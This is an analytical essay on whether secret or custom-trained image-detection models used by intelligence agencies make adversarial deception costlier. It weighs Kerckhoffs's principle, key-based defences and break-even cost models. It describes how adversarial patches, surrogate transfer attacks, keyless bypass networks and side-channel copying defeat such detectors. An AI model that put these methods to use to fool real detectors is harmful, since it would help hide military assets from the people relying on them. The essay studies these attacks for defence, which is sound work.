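# Do secret or custom-trained analytic models make deception more costly for an adversary?

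## How an unseen analytic model can be deceived

An analytic model is a machine-learning model that detects, classifies, ranks or summarises collected material for intelligence analysts. Agencies run these models on satellite photographs, intercepted signals and text, mainly because they collect far more than people can look through. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency turns imagery and maps into intelligence. Its overview *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* predicts that data of this kind may triple within five to ten years.

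Anyone who wants to hide something from an intelligence agency that uses an analytic model, or show it something false, must deceive the model as well as the analyst. Before D-Day, the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Pas de Calais, and German photo interpreters took them for an invasion force. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* uses this episode to explain why pattern-matching software is open to the same trick. Models also give an adversary a new opportunity to rehearse the deception. If the agency uses a model that anyone can buy, the adversary can buy a copy and try disguises on it until one works. If the agency keeps its model secret, the adversary has to rehearse on a different model and hope that the result carries over.

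### One image, from sensor to analyst

Suppose a satellite photographs a forest road where an army has parked a mobile missile launcher. Software on the ground corrects the image and cuts it into tiles. A detector, which is one kind of analytic model, draws a box around each object that resembles a vehicle and scores the resemblance. The software turns boxes that score above a threshold into alerts and drops the rest. At NGA, such alerts go to analysts, to the people who direct further collection, and to other military systems. An analyst opens the tile, decides whether the object is a launcher, and writes the report.

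In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who was NGA's director for analysis, wants it to become the default for machines to detect first and people to judge afterwards. She says US agencies still rely mostly on people scanning images by hand, so the pipeline above is partly a description of present practice and partly a forecast.

If the detector misses the launcher, it draws no box and sends no alert. Nobody opens the tile, and the analyst's queue looks the same as it would if there were no launcher. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of NGA, said he worries more about the threats his analysts might miss than about those he knows of. The more an agency relies on machine-first detection, the fewer chances it has to catch such a miss later.

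An analyst can at least see a false alarm, and can dismiss it after a few minutes looking at the tile. But several hundred false alarms use up the working day and may pull satellites away from the real launcher. The Belfer Center points out that they can also make operators lose trust in a system and switch it off. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for a working group of US defence and intelligence bodies, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) also distinguish attacks that slip something past a model from attacks that make its answers useless.

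### Adversarial examples

A camouflage net over the launcher might cause a miss, but it would defeat a human viewer too. An adversarial example is something narrower: an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong while a person would still recognise it. In symbols, let *x* be the original image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The attacker looks for an altered image *x′* such that

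f(x′) ≠ y, while ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set ε at 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 16. The limit is needed because the attacker could otherwise swap the photograph of a launcher for one of trees.

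A pixel limit makes sense for an attacker who can edit the image file. The army in the example owns the launcher and not the satellite, so it has to alter the physical scene. It is limited by how large a pattern it can lay on the vehicle, which colours a printer can reproduce, and whether the pattern still works in shade or at an angle. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested this with car-roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, designed with full knowledge of the detector. When they pasted the patch into images digitally, the detector's mean average precision (a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones) dropped from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the designed pattern, and the detector's confidence scores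 support this. But the random patch alone caused about seven tenths of the drop in precision, so covering part of a car roof is already a fair disguise.

They also printed the patches and filmed real cars. From about 40 metres up, the roof patch cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Results varied more from a drone at 60 metres, and in one sunlit test confidence stayed at 75% of normal. All the tests were filmed from much closer than a satellite would be.

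### Attacking through a stand-in

Woo and Lee had the target model on their own computer. An adversary who lacks it can attempt a transfer attack, which has three steps:

1. Choose a surrogate, meaning a model that the attacker holds and uses as a stand-in for the unseen target. It might be a public vehicle detector.
2. Alter the input until the surrogate errs. Because the attacker has the surrogate's inner workings, software can calculate for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker pushes the output towards a mistake. It moves all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, recalculates, and repeats.
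3. Present the altered input to the target. For a satellite this means painting or covering the launcher accordingly and parking it in the open.

When the third step works, it is because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Its success rate varies widely. Wang and colleagues ran a basic attack for ten rounds on a surrogate, the common image classifier ResNet-50, using 1,000 everyday photographs. The altered images fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time, but fooled seven other models with no special defences between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time. A stronger method in the same comparison, with the same surrogate and pixel limit, succeeded between 46% and 85% of the time. A transfer rate therefore reflects the attack as much as the target, and an old figure may be a poor guide to what a present-day attacker can do.

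Those classifiers work on ordinary photographs, which differ greatly from intelligence imagery. Closer to the subject, *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested patches against three vehicle detectors that combine visible and infrared drone images. A patch made on one detector defeated the others in 59% to 91% of cases. Three detectors tested on one public dataset are weak evidence about a classified system, but they show that attacks can also transfer between models that don't use ordinary photographs.

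### What the adversary knows and whether it gets an answer

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers by how much they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its design, its training data and its weights, the numbers inside the network that are set by training. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the design but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target's internals. Researchers test against white-box attackers because they are the worst case, much as cryptographers following Kerckhoffs's principle assume that the enemy has everything except the key.

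Whether a black-box attacker can query the target matters a great deal for intelligence work. An attacker who can do so submits an image, reads the answer, adjusts the image and tries again. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that use this feedback can often fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries, without any knowledge of its internals. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) call having no feedback the hardest position for an attacker. Their example is malware that must get past a scanner its author cannot query.

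An adversary of an intelligence service is usually in the position of that malware author. It does not learn whether the detector found anything in a satellite image. It might infer something from a later strike or diplomatic protest, but such signs come late and do not show whether a model, an analyst or an informant was responsible. The one large exception is when the agency uses a commercial model, because the adversary can then buy its own copy and query it as often as it likes.

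Suya and colleagues found that most attacks that don't query the target assume a surrogate model trained on the same dataset as the target or on the same kind of data. They found hardly any work on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's private collection, although they think this may be the most realistic case. Published transfer rates therefore probably overstate somewhat how often an adversary would succeed against a privately trained model.

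### What the defender can hide or vary

The agency's choice of model determines how much of this the adversary can know. Many modern models have a pretrained backbone, which turns an image into features (numbers that summarise its shapes and textures), and a smaller part built on top for the particular task. The kinds of model differ in what is public about the backbone.

| Kind of model | What it is | What an adversary can obtain |
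|---|---|---|
| Shared | A commercial model, or one whose developer publishes the weights, used as supplied | The same model |
| Adapted | A shared model that the agency trains further on its own data | The public model it started from, backbone included |
| Bespoke | A model trained from the start for one government user, with no public backbone | Only surrogates that it picks or builds by guesswork |

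All but the last have clear counterparts in current practice. NGA contracts for commercial computer-vision products that detect objects, which comes close to using a shared model when the vendor also sells to others. The agency is also moving towards adapted models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports Whitworth saying in May 2025 that NGA was starting to train the best industry models on its own body of reporting. Woo and Lee's detector was also an adapted model, trained first on a large collection of everyday photographs and then on overhead pictures of cars, though both sets were public.

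Whichever kind it chooses, an agency has several things that it can conceal or change:

- The design, meaning how the layers of the network fit together and how the system prepares an image before the model receives it.
- The weights. Two training runs with the same design and data still end with different weights if they start from different random numbers.
- The training data, such as classified imagery that no outsider has.
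- The labels that people attach to that data. A model may have one category for all tanks or, as Pierson says targeting requires, separate ones for the T-72 and the T-90, and an attacker whose surrogate uses other categories has to guess how they correspond. Labels are expensive: NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on them.
- The time that one version stays in use. Replacing the deployed model on a schedule, or after a suspected compromise, is called rotation. Pierson complains that US procurement freezes a model at the moment of approval. Her concern is that it goes out of date, but a frozen model also gives an adversary years in which to find something that works.

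### Measuring success

Three easily confused measures recur in the research. Clean accuracy is the target's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. Adversarial accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered. The transfer success rate is the share of altered inputs, made using a surrogate, that also fool the target. An imaginary test runs two detectors on the same 1,000 images, each showing one launcher, and assumes that the attack never makes a missed launcher easier to find.

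| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found with no attack | 900 | 600 |
| Launchers found under attack | 630 | 480 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 63% | 48% |
| Transfer success rate, among launchers first found | 30% | 20% |

Detector B has the lower transfer success rate, so by that measure it is harder to attack, but it is still the worse detector to own. When an army tries to hide a launcher, B misses it 52% of the time, compared with 37% for A, and B misses 40% even when the army does nothing. An agency that replaces a strong commercial model with a weaker secret one of its own may therefore miss more launchers through ordinary error than it catches by being harder to deceive.

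Studies count successful attacks differently. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only images that the target got right before the attack, as do the table and *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated attacks on radar target recognition. The formula in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by all images, so an object that the target would have missed anyway counts as a success for the attacker. By that formula, detector B would score 52% and detector A 37%, reversing their ranking. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar objection to measures that mix transfer with the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) instead reports adversarial accuracy, which averaged 33% where surrogates and targets both had ordinary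 training. Converting that figure to a success rate requires knowing the targets' accuracy before the attack.

The choice of surrogate can affect the result even more than the choice of formula. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of faked face images and attacked each one through the others. Averaged over all surrogates, one attack method succeeded 7% of the time and another 20%. When they drew on both methods and on every surrogate that had neither the target's backbone nor its full set of faked training images, at least one altered version of an image worked 64% of the time. That figure is an upper limit, since an attacker who gets no reply cannot tell which version to use, and an army can paint its launcher only one way at a time. The averages understate how often a careful adversary would succeed, because it would not pick a surrogate at random.

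Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding a model and its data does not make it robust. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found that many attacks meant to hide objects are impractical in the field, partly because they require so much knowledge of the target. Both findings can be right, because secrecy may fail to stop an attack but still make it slower, more expensive and less certain to succeed. An agency needs to know how much an unfamiliar design, private data and labels, and frequent replacement each raise the adversary's costs.

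## What Kerckhoffs's principle says and whether it fits a trained model

Security engineers usually advise against relying on a secret design. The advice goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about ciphers for the French army in 1883. A cipher consists of a method for scrambling messages and a key, which is a short secret that selects one of the many ways the method can scramble them. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about the method but not the key. If the principle also applies to analytic models, an agency that pays for a secret model should expect to lose the protection that secrecy provides.

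### From army ciphers to computer security

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that many officers would share through a long war. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and that its capture by the enemy must cause no trouble. The third is that officers must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The other four are that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use.

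Kerckhoffs objected to keeping tables, code dictionaries and machines secret, because too many people would carry them and the army might lose one in any engagement. He therefore condemned the code dictionary that the French army was using. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's perforated-plate cipher, although he thought it unbreakable, mainly because the plate had to stay secret. He closed by writing, in a line that the French cipher association ARCSI quotes, that the value of a war cipher is inversely proportional to the secrecy it requires.

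Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the idea a mathematical form in 1949. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon describes a cipher as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ. The key *i* selects one of them, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E:

E = TᵢM.

The enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, but not *i*. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which cipher they face. He replied that an unknown type of cipher can count as part of the key. He also thought it realistic in the long run to assume that the enemy knows the system, since "one must expect his system to be found out eventually".

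Counting the design as part of the key gives a rough measure of how much hiding it helps. If a codebreaker thinks the enemy is equally likely to be using any of eight ciphers, that uncertainty adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the key. By comparison, even a simple pencil-and-paper cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another at random has an 88-bit key. An agency that picks its backbone model from eight well-known ones gets only three bits from hiding the choice.

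The comparison slightly understates how well secrecy protects the agency. A codebreaker can check a guess by seeing whether the message makes sense, while an adversary that gets no answer from the agency's detector has no way to check. But the adversary may not need to guess if it can find one disguise that works against all eight.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied the principle to computers under the name "open design". It argues that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it. The paper adds that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

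Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the "work factor", a comparison of the effort needed to get round a protection with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second will finish in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the idea fits computers imperfectly, because an attacker may have to wait for a hardware fault or hunt for a programming error, and nobody can say how long that will take. They offer all their principles as warnings, to which a designer may find exceptions.

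### The argument against secret designs

Together these writers supply an argument with three premises:

1. Secret designs get out sooner or later.
2. Replacing a design is expensive, while replacing a key is cheap.
3. A design that outsiders cannot examine keeps mistakes that they would have found.

The conclusion is that security should not rest on the secrecy of a design.

Kerckhoffs gave examples of secrets getting out. In one, during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, expects the same of models, since an insider may leak one or an adversary may take apart a device that runs it. He adds that an attacker can build a substitute from a hidden model's answers. An adversary of an intelligence service,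 however, rarely sees those answers.

An agency can object that its model is easier to keep secret than an army codebook, because the model may run on a few guarded servers and the analysts who read its alerts never handle the weights. A late leak also does less damage, because an enemy who obtains an old cipher key can read every message it has stored, whereas an army that obtains an old detector cannot disguise a launcher that the agency found last year. A leak can still do harm, since the old detector may be a good surrogate for its successor, but the agency will already have benefited from the time the model was secret.

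Kerckhoffs was less confident than his followers that keys could be replaced easily. Some officers of his day argued that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, provided its key was changed often. He answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer and that solving one message exposes every other in the same key. He thought the ability to change keys at will was essential, but a "deceptive advantage" to count on amid the accidents of a long campaign. A model takes longer to change than a key, because new weights require a training run and fresh tests, and a new design also requires engineering. A model's weights are therefore harder to replace than a cipher's key but easier to replace than the cipher's method.

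Two of Kerckhoffs's examples support the case for outside testing. One Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch while the head of its cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer, his own son, to try without it, and the officer produced the text within hours. In the other example, Russian nihilists rearranged the letters of a message twice but used the same keyword both times. Kerckhoffs calls this a very serious fault, and Russian codebreakers seem to have solved the cipher fairly quickly. He wanted military schools to teach their cipher openly, partly because officers who had studied codebreaking would make fewer blunders.

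Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how this idea developed in computer security. Companies now pay outsiders to report flaws, and conferences publish papers devoted to breaking systems. The theory is that if enough people look, somebody will spot each mistake. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to learn from this experience, but they discuss openness about AI in general and do not study how to protect models from deception.

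An agency could reply that it can test in private, using people with security clearances. The US National Security Agency did something like this with Skipjack, a cipher it designed for government use and classified, partly to preserve police access to encrypted calls. In 1993 Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning and three other outside cryptographers inspected it and reported that its strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. After the agency declassified Skipjack in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack that worked on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling but did not break the full cipher. The private review had reached the right conclusion, but the public could learn how narrow the safety margin was only after the agency published the algorithm.

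Public testing also achieves less for a model than for a cipher. A cipher earns trust by surviving years of public attack, but image classifiers have no such record. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, called it an open problem to train a classifier that is both accurate and generally robust to small alterations. Outsiders who examine a detector will therefore find weaknesses its owner may not know how to repair, and if they publish their findings, the adversary can read them too.

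Many defenders of secrecy accept this argument and want to hide the design only as an extra layer of protection on a system that is already sound. Hall and colleagues grant that this can work, since an attacker must first find out what it is attacking. They object to obscurity as the main protection, and their approach does not require disclosing every detail. The game-theoretic analysis in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) goes further, indicating that an attacker who learns only whether a model has defences can sometimes do more damage.

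An analytic model has difficulty meeting the condition that the system already be sound. Skipjack was strong even with its design exposed, but Woo and Lee's car-roof patch showed that an ordinary detector is not. Secrecy can be an extra layer for an intelligence agency only if something besides the model, such as an analyst, a radar satellite or an informant, would catch what the model misses. If the agency relies on the detector alone, secrecy is the main protection and the warning applies in full.

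### Looking for the key

Kerckhoffs proposed keeping only the key secret. To apply his principle to a trained model, an agency would have to find a part of the model that could serve as the key. That part would need to be random, small enough to guard, quick to change, and useless to anyone who has only a close approximation of it.

That last property takes careful design even in a cipher. Shannon calculated that a machine trying a million keys a second would need trillions of years to get through the keys of the 88-bit alphabet cipher. Yet puzzle-solvers break it by hand, because they can test the key in pieces. They guess which symbol stands for E, see whether the guess fits, and move on to the next letter. If each test rules out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests are enough. Shannon called this piecemeal testing the crucial weakness of most ciphers. To prevent it, he proposed mixing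 the message and key so thoroughly that a small change anywhere alters the whole result. In a good modern cipher, decrypting a message with a key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish.

The weights are the obvious candidate for a model's key, since the model cannot run without them. But Shannon wanted small changes to a cipher's input or key to change its output greatly, while a good detector should give the same answer when the light changes or a few pixels differ. It tolerates errors in its weights in much the same way.

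Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, measured the difference. They simulated a thief who records a chip's power consumption while it computes and works out the secret numbers from the recordings, which were free of noise. Qaiss and colleagues attacked classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories and, for comparison, AES, the standard modern cipher.

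| What the thief wants | Recordings needed |
|---|---|
| The AES key | Fewer than 10 |
| A copy of an 8-layer classifier that is as accurate as the original | About 5,000 |
| The exact weights of a simple classifier | Can exceed 150,000 |
| An equally accurate copy of an 11-layer classifier | About 20,000 |
| An equally accurate copy of a 21-layer classifier | More than 200,000 |

Exact weights are far harder to steal by this route than a cipher key. But the thief can use a working copy instead, which for the small classifier took about a thirtieth of the recordings. The copy works despite its errors because later steps in the network erase many of them. For example, one common step replaces every negative number with zero, which removes the error when the wrong number and the correct one are both negative.

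Even part of a model is useful to an attacker. When Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers that the thief had recovered and retrained the rest, adversarial examples made on the retrained model fooled the original more often than those made on a surrogate trained from scratch. The more layers the thief had, the better the examples transferred. With realistic noise, the attack failed at the first layer, so it is not a practical way to steal an agency's model today. The finding that approximate copies help an attacker matters more here, because it should hold however the thief obtained them.

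### A thought experiment

Suppose a spy brings the adversary the complete design document for the agency's launcher detector. It describes the layers, how the images are prepared, the labels, the training procedure and the kinds of photographs in the training set. The adversary does not get the weights or the photographs themselves.

The equivalent document for AES would be worthless to an adversary, because the standard is public. With the detector's document, the adversary can train its own detector on whatever pictures of launchers it has. The weights will differ from the agency's, but the adversary only needs a disguise that the agency's detector will miss. The stronger attack in Wang and colleagues' comparison often transferred between classifiers of everyday photographs without any such document. The document should help further, since it removes most of the guesswork about which surrogate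 to build.

A disguise developed from the document would also survive a change of weights. The adversary could use the document to train ten detectors, each from a different random start, and look for a disguise that fools all ten. If the agency then retrained its own detector, the new one would be of the same kind as those ten. By contrast, when an army changes its cipher key, what the enemy learned about the old key doesn't help it read new messages. Even with the document, the adversary could not confirm that its disguise works on the real detector.

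The private photographs come closer to a key in one respect, because the adversary cannot recreate them from the document. But they make a poor key in other respects. They are not random, since every picture of a launcher shows the same kind of object, and the army that owns the launcher can photograph it as often as it likes. The agency also cannot replace them with something unrelated after a leak, because next year's launchers will look much like this year's.

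### Classifiers with a secret key

A model has no natural key, but a designer can add one. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, did so with Kerckhoffs explicitly in mind. In their system a block P rearranges the pixels of each image *x* in an order that the secret key *k* determines. The classifier *f* learns from rearranged images and gives the label

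ŷ = f(P(x, k)).

The rearranged image looks like static to a person. The pictures in their tests had 28 × 28 pixels, which can be arranged in 784! orders, a number with more than 1,900 digits. The order is unrelated to the training data, so an attacker cannot learn it from that data. Taran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label of any image, but does not know the key and cannot see the rearranged image. They report that the system resisted two standard attacks well on grey pictures of digits and clothing.

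They also noted that it would fail if an attacker could see P's output, because the attacker could then easily discover the key. And they assumed that nobody could train a "bypass" to replace the secret block in a reasonable time.

Rusu and colleagues later trained such a bypass against a related defence. Their attacker has the training data and the classifier's weights θ, and lacks only the key. The attacker leaves the weights alone, puts an ordinary network *h* where the secret block was, and adjusts the numbers ψ inside *h* until the classifier labels the training images correctly again:

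ψ* = argmin E[ L( f_θ(h_ψ(x)), y ) ].

Here L measures how far the classifier's answer is from the correct label *y*, and E averages over the training images. The attacker never learns the key and only needs an *h* whose output the classifier can use. Software can then calculate through *h* and *f* which pixels to change. Rusu and colleagues used this method to break a published defence that other researchers had thought robust.

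Earlier tests had missed the possibility of a bypass that requires no key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the defence withstood simulated attackers who guessed keys or trained a substitute model with a key of their own. Rusu and colleagues then proposed a defence whose key is a 64-bit number. It hindered the bypass too, but the bypass was more effective than the other attacks they tried, and they declined to call the classifier robust. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) proposes another key-based defence and acknowledges that earlier ones remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

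Some secrets may protect better than others. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) includes a defence that disturbs an eavesdropper's data according to a fixed, public rule. After the eavesdropper retrained with the same rule, the accuracy of one of its models rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The researchers call such a rule obfuscation and expect better protection from a secret pattern that the defender draws afresh for every use. An agency could similarly vary how it prepares images, although the result concerns eavesdropping on chips and provides little evidence about disguised launchers.

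A secret key of this kind would help an agency most if the weights had leaked but the key had not. That could happen if the key were stored in separate hardware, but a thief could copy both if they were on the same server. An adversary with neither the weights nor the key cannot train the bypass, because the bypass needs the weights. For that adversary, the key is one more unknown in the design and may make its surrogate a poorer match for the target. Only a transfer test can show how much poorer.

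## What it means to raise an adversary's costs

Suppose such a test shows that a secret detector cuts an army's chance of hiding its launcher from 65% to 55%. Whether the army changes its plans depends on what it stands to gain, what it would lose if the disguise failed and how much work the disguise takes. Kerckhoffs's principle does not account for these factors. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, objects that cryptographers no longer assume attackers have unlimited computing power but still assume they will find any attack program that could exist. Real attackers run short of ideas, staff and time. A defence that uses these up may be worth having even if attackers could eventually defeat it.

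### Five kinds of cost

A secret or custom-trained model can make deception more expensive in five ways:

- The army has to prepare more. It must collect images, train one or more surrogates, and design and build the disguise.
- The disguise is less likely to work, because the surrogate is a poorer match for the target.
- The army cannot be sure how likely the disguise is to work, since it gets no answers from the real detector.
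- The army may pay a penalty if the agency sees through the disguise. Analysts then know where the launcher is and what the next disguise may look like.
- A disguise that worked may not work for long. Once the agency replaces its model, the army may have to prepare again.

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) build several of these costs into a game between an attacker and the owner of an image classifier. They separate one-time costs, such as training a surrogate, from the costs of each attack. The attacker receives a reward if an attack succeeds and may take a loss if it fails, so it attacks only if it expects a net gain.

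### The break-even success rate

Let V be the gain from a successful deception, L the loss from a failed one, C the cost of preparation and p the chance of success. On average the attacker can expect

pV − (1 − p)L − C.

This is positive when p(V + L) is greater than L + C. The break-even success rate, below which the attack isn't worth attempting, is therefore

p* = (L + C) / (V + L).

Samsinger and colleagues derive the same expression, except that their C includes only the cost of each further attack, because their attacker has already incurred the cost of its surrogate by the time it decides whether to attack.

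If V = 10, L = 5 and C = 1, in arbitrary units, the break-even rate is 6/15, or 0.40. An army with a 65% chance of success expects to gain 3.75 units. If a secret detector lowers the chance to 55%, the army expects to gain 2.25 units and still goes ahead. If the secrecy also forces the army to build several surrogates, raising C to 4, the break-even rate rises to 9/15, or 0.60. With a 55% chance, the army now expects to lose 0.75 units, so it gives up. With a 65% chance, it would have gone ahead despite the higher cost.

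A measure deters an adversary only if it brings the chance of success below the break-even rate, either by lowering the chance or by raising the rate. Anyone who claims that a secret model makes deception meaningfully harder should therefore be able to estimate roughly how close the adversary's chance of success was to the break-even rate. A ten-point cut in that chance that doesn't deter the army still has some value, because the agency finds 45 of every 100 disguised launchers instead of 35.

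The result is sensitive to the other two numbers as well.

| Case | V | L | C | Break-even rate | Does an army with a 55% chance go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Preparation costs more | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | No |
| The same, but failure costs nothing | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 | Yes |
| The same, but success is worth more | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.16 | Yes |

L is only the extra harm that a failed disguise does to an army, and it may well be zero. If the army has to drive its launchers through the forest anyway, the agency would have found them without the disguise too. But if the army could have left its launcher in a bunker and brought it out because it trusted the disguise, it loses the launcher. Secrecy is much more likely to deter an army in this second position. Samsinger and colleagues think the penalty for a failed attack on a classifier is usually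 negligible, because such attacks mostly go unpunished. If the attack also takes few resources, even a slight chance of success is enough to justify trying it.

Higher costs are least likely to deter the deceptions that an agency most needs to stop, as the last row shows. Hiding preparations for a surprise attack is worth so much to the army that the break-even rate is very low. To bring the rate back up to 0.60, the agency would have to raise the cost of preparation from 4 units to 28.

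### How often the adversary can reuse its work

An adversary can reuse a surrogate and a disguise once it has built them. If the preparation costs I and the disguise works for n attempts, each attempt's share is I/n. A preparation cost of 12 units spread over twelve attempts is 1 unit per attempt. If the agency replaces its model after three attempts, the share rises to 4 units, and the break-even rate in the example rises from 0.40 to 0.60. This is the simplest argument for rotating models, and it assumes that the new model forces the adversary to start again from nothing.

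The number of victims matters in the same way. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that an attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals who want money therefore prefer to attack popular software. By the same reasoning, a disguise that defeats a commercial detector may work against every agency that bought the detector, while one made for a custom model fools only a single agency. The paper makes an exception for attackers with a specific, valuable target. An army hiding from one rival service is such an attacker, and it may not care how many other agencies it could fool.

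### Who gives up first

Higher costs first drive away the people with the least to gain, and an agency might want some of them to stay. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) model searchers who choose which system to examine for flaws. Honest searchers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and hostile ones exploit them. Examining a system has a cost only if the system is closed. Hostile searchers tend to gain more from finding a flaw, so they are more willing to bear that cost.

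The break-even formula gives the same result. Suppose searchers lose nothing by failing and examining a closed system costs 4 units. A researcher who would gain 3 units from reporting a flaw will never look. A spy who would gain 10 units will look if the chance of finding the flaw first is above 40%. Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers, hostile ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

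The proof depends on assumptions that fit an intelligence agency's model badly. It assumes that anyone who bears the cost can examine the closed system, but an adversary may be unable to reach the agency's detector however much it spends. It also assumes that honest searchers help because owners can repair the weaknesses they report, but weaknesses in classifiers are often hard to repair. Even the simplest version of the proof, with two searchers, requires a hostile searcher to gain at least twice what the examination costs. If the examination costs more than half that gain, examining the closed system may not be worthwhile for anyone.

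Park and Park add that AI tools have let many more people search for software flaws. If they also make disguises easier to design, C will fall, and a secret model that deters an army today may not do so in a few years.

### What uncertainty costs

The formula does not include uncertainty about the chance of success. If an army thinks its chance is equally likely to be 35% or 75%, and it cares only about its average result, it will act as if it were sure of the average, 55%.

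But uncertainty can hurt the army in two ways. A commander who cannot tolerate a failure may insist on much better odds than break-even. The army also loses the ability to choose when to act. In the example with C = 4, an army that could test its design before paying for the disguise would learn its chance of success. It would stay at home if the chance was 35% and go ahead if it was 75%, expecting to gain 2.25 units. An army that can't test knows only the average chance, which is below 0.60, so it never goes ahead. By withholding answers, the agency prevents some deceptions that would probably have worked. Training data that the adversary has never seen adds to this uncertainty.

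An army may also overrate its chances and attack when it shouldn't. The agency therefore needs to know what the adversary believes, which is hard to find out. *Adversarial classification* (2018) models an attacker from the defender's point of view. It treats the attacker's gains and costs as fairly easy to describe, and the attacker's estimate of the chance of detection as harder to describe.

The agency could announce that its detector is excellent, but the adversary cannot check the claim. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) study a similar problem in cyber deterrence, where an attacker is unsure how capable the defender is and the defender can send only free, unverifiable messages. Secrecy hides a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses, so a very good secret detector may catch many launchers without deterring anyone.

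Attackers can also learn from experience. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) analyse a repeated game in which the attacker updates its beliefs after each signal from the defender and after each contest. They find that secrecy and deception can give the defender more security for its money, sometimes for more than one round. An army that seldom finds out whether a detector noticed its launcher should learn more slowly than the attacker in this model.

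### Secrecy as a game

So far we have assumed that the army's chance of success is fixed. In practice, each side chooses with the other in mind, which limits how much the agency gains by hiding a choice.

Police at Los Angeles airport have used game theory to decide where to put checkpoints and dog patrols. Suppose they can check only one of two equally important roads each day and choose it by tossing a coin. A smuggler who knows about the coin toss still has a 50% chance of meeting the checkpoint, but one who knows the result can take the other road. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender does equally well whether or not the attacker has seen its random policy. The police can therefore publish their policy as long as they keep each day's result secret.

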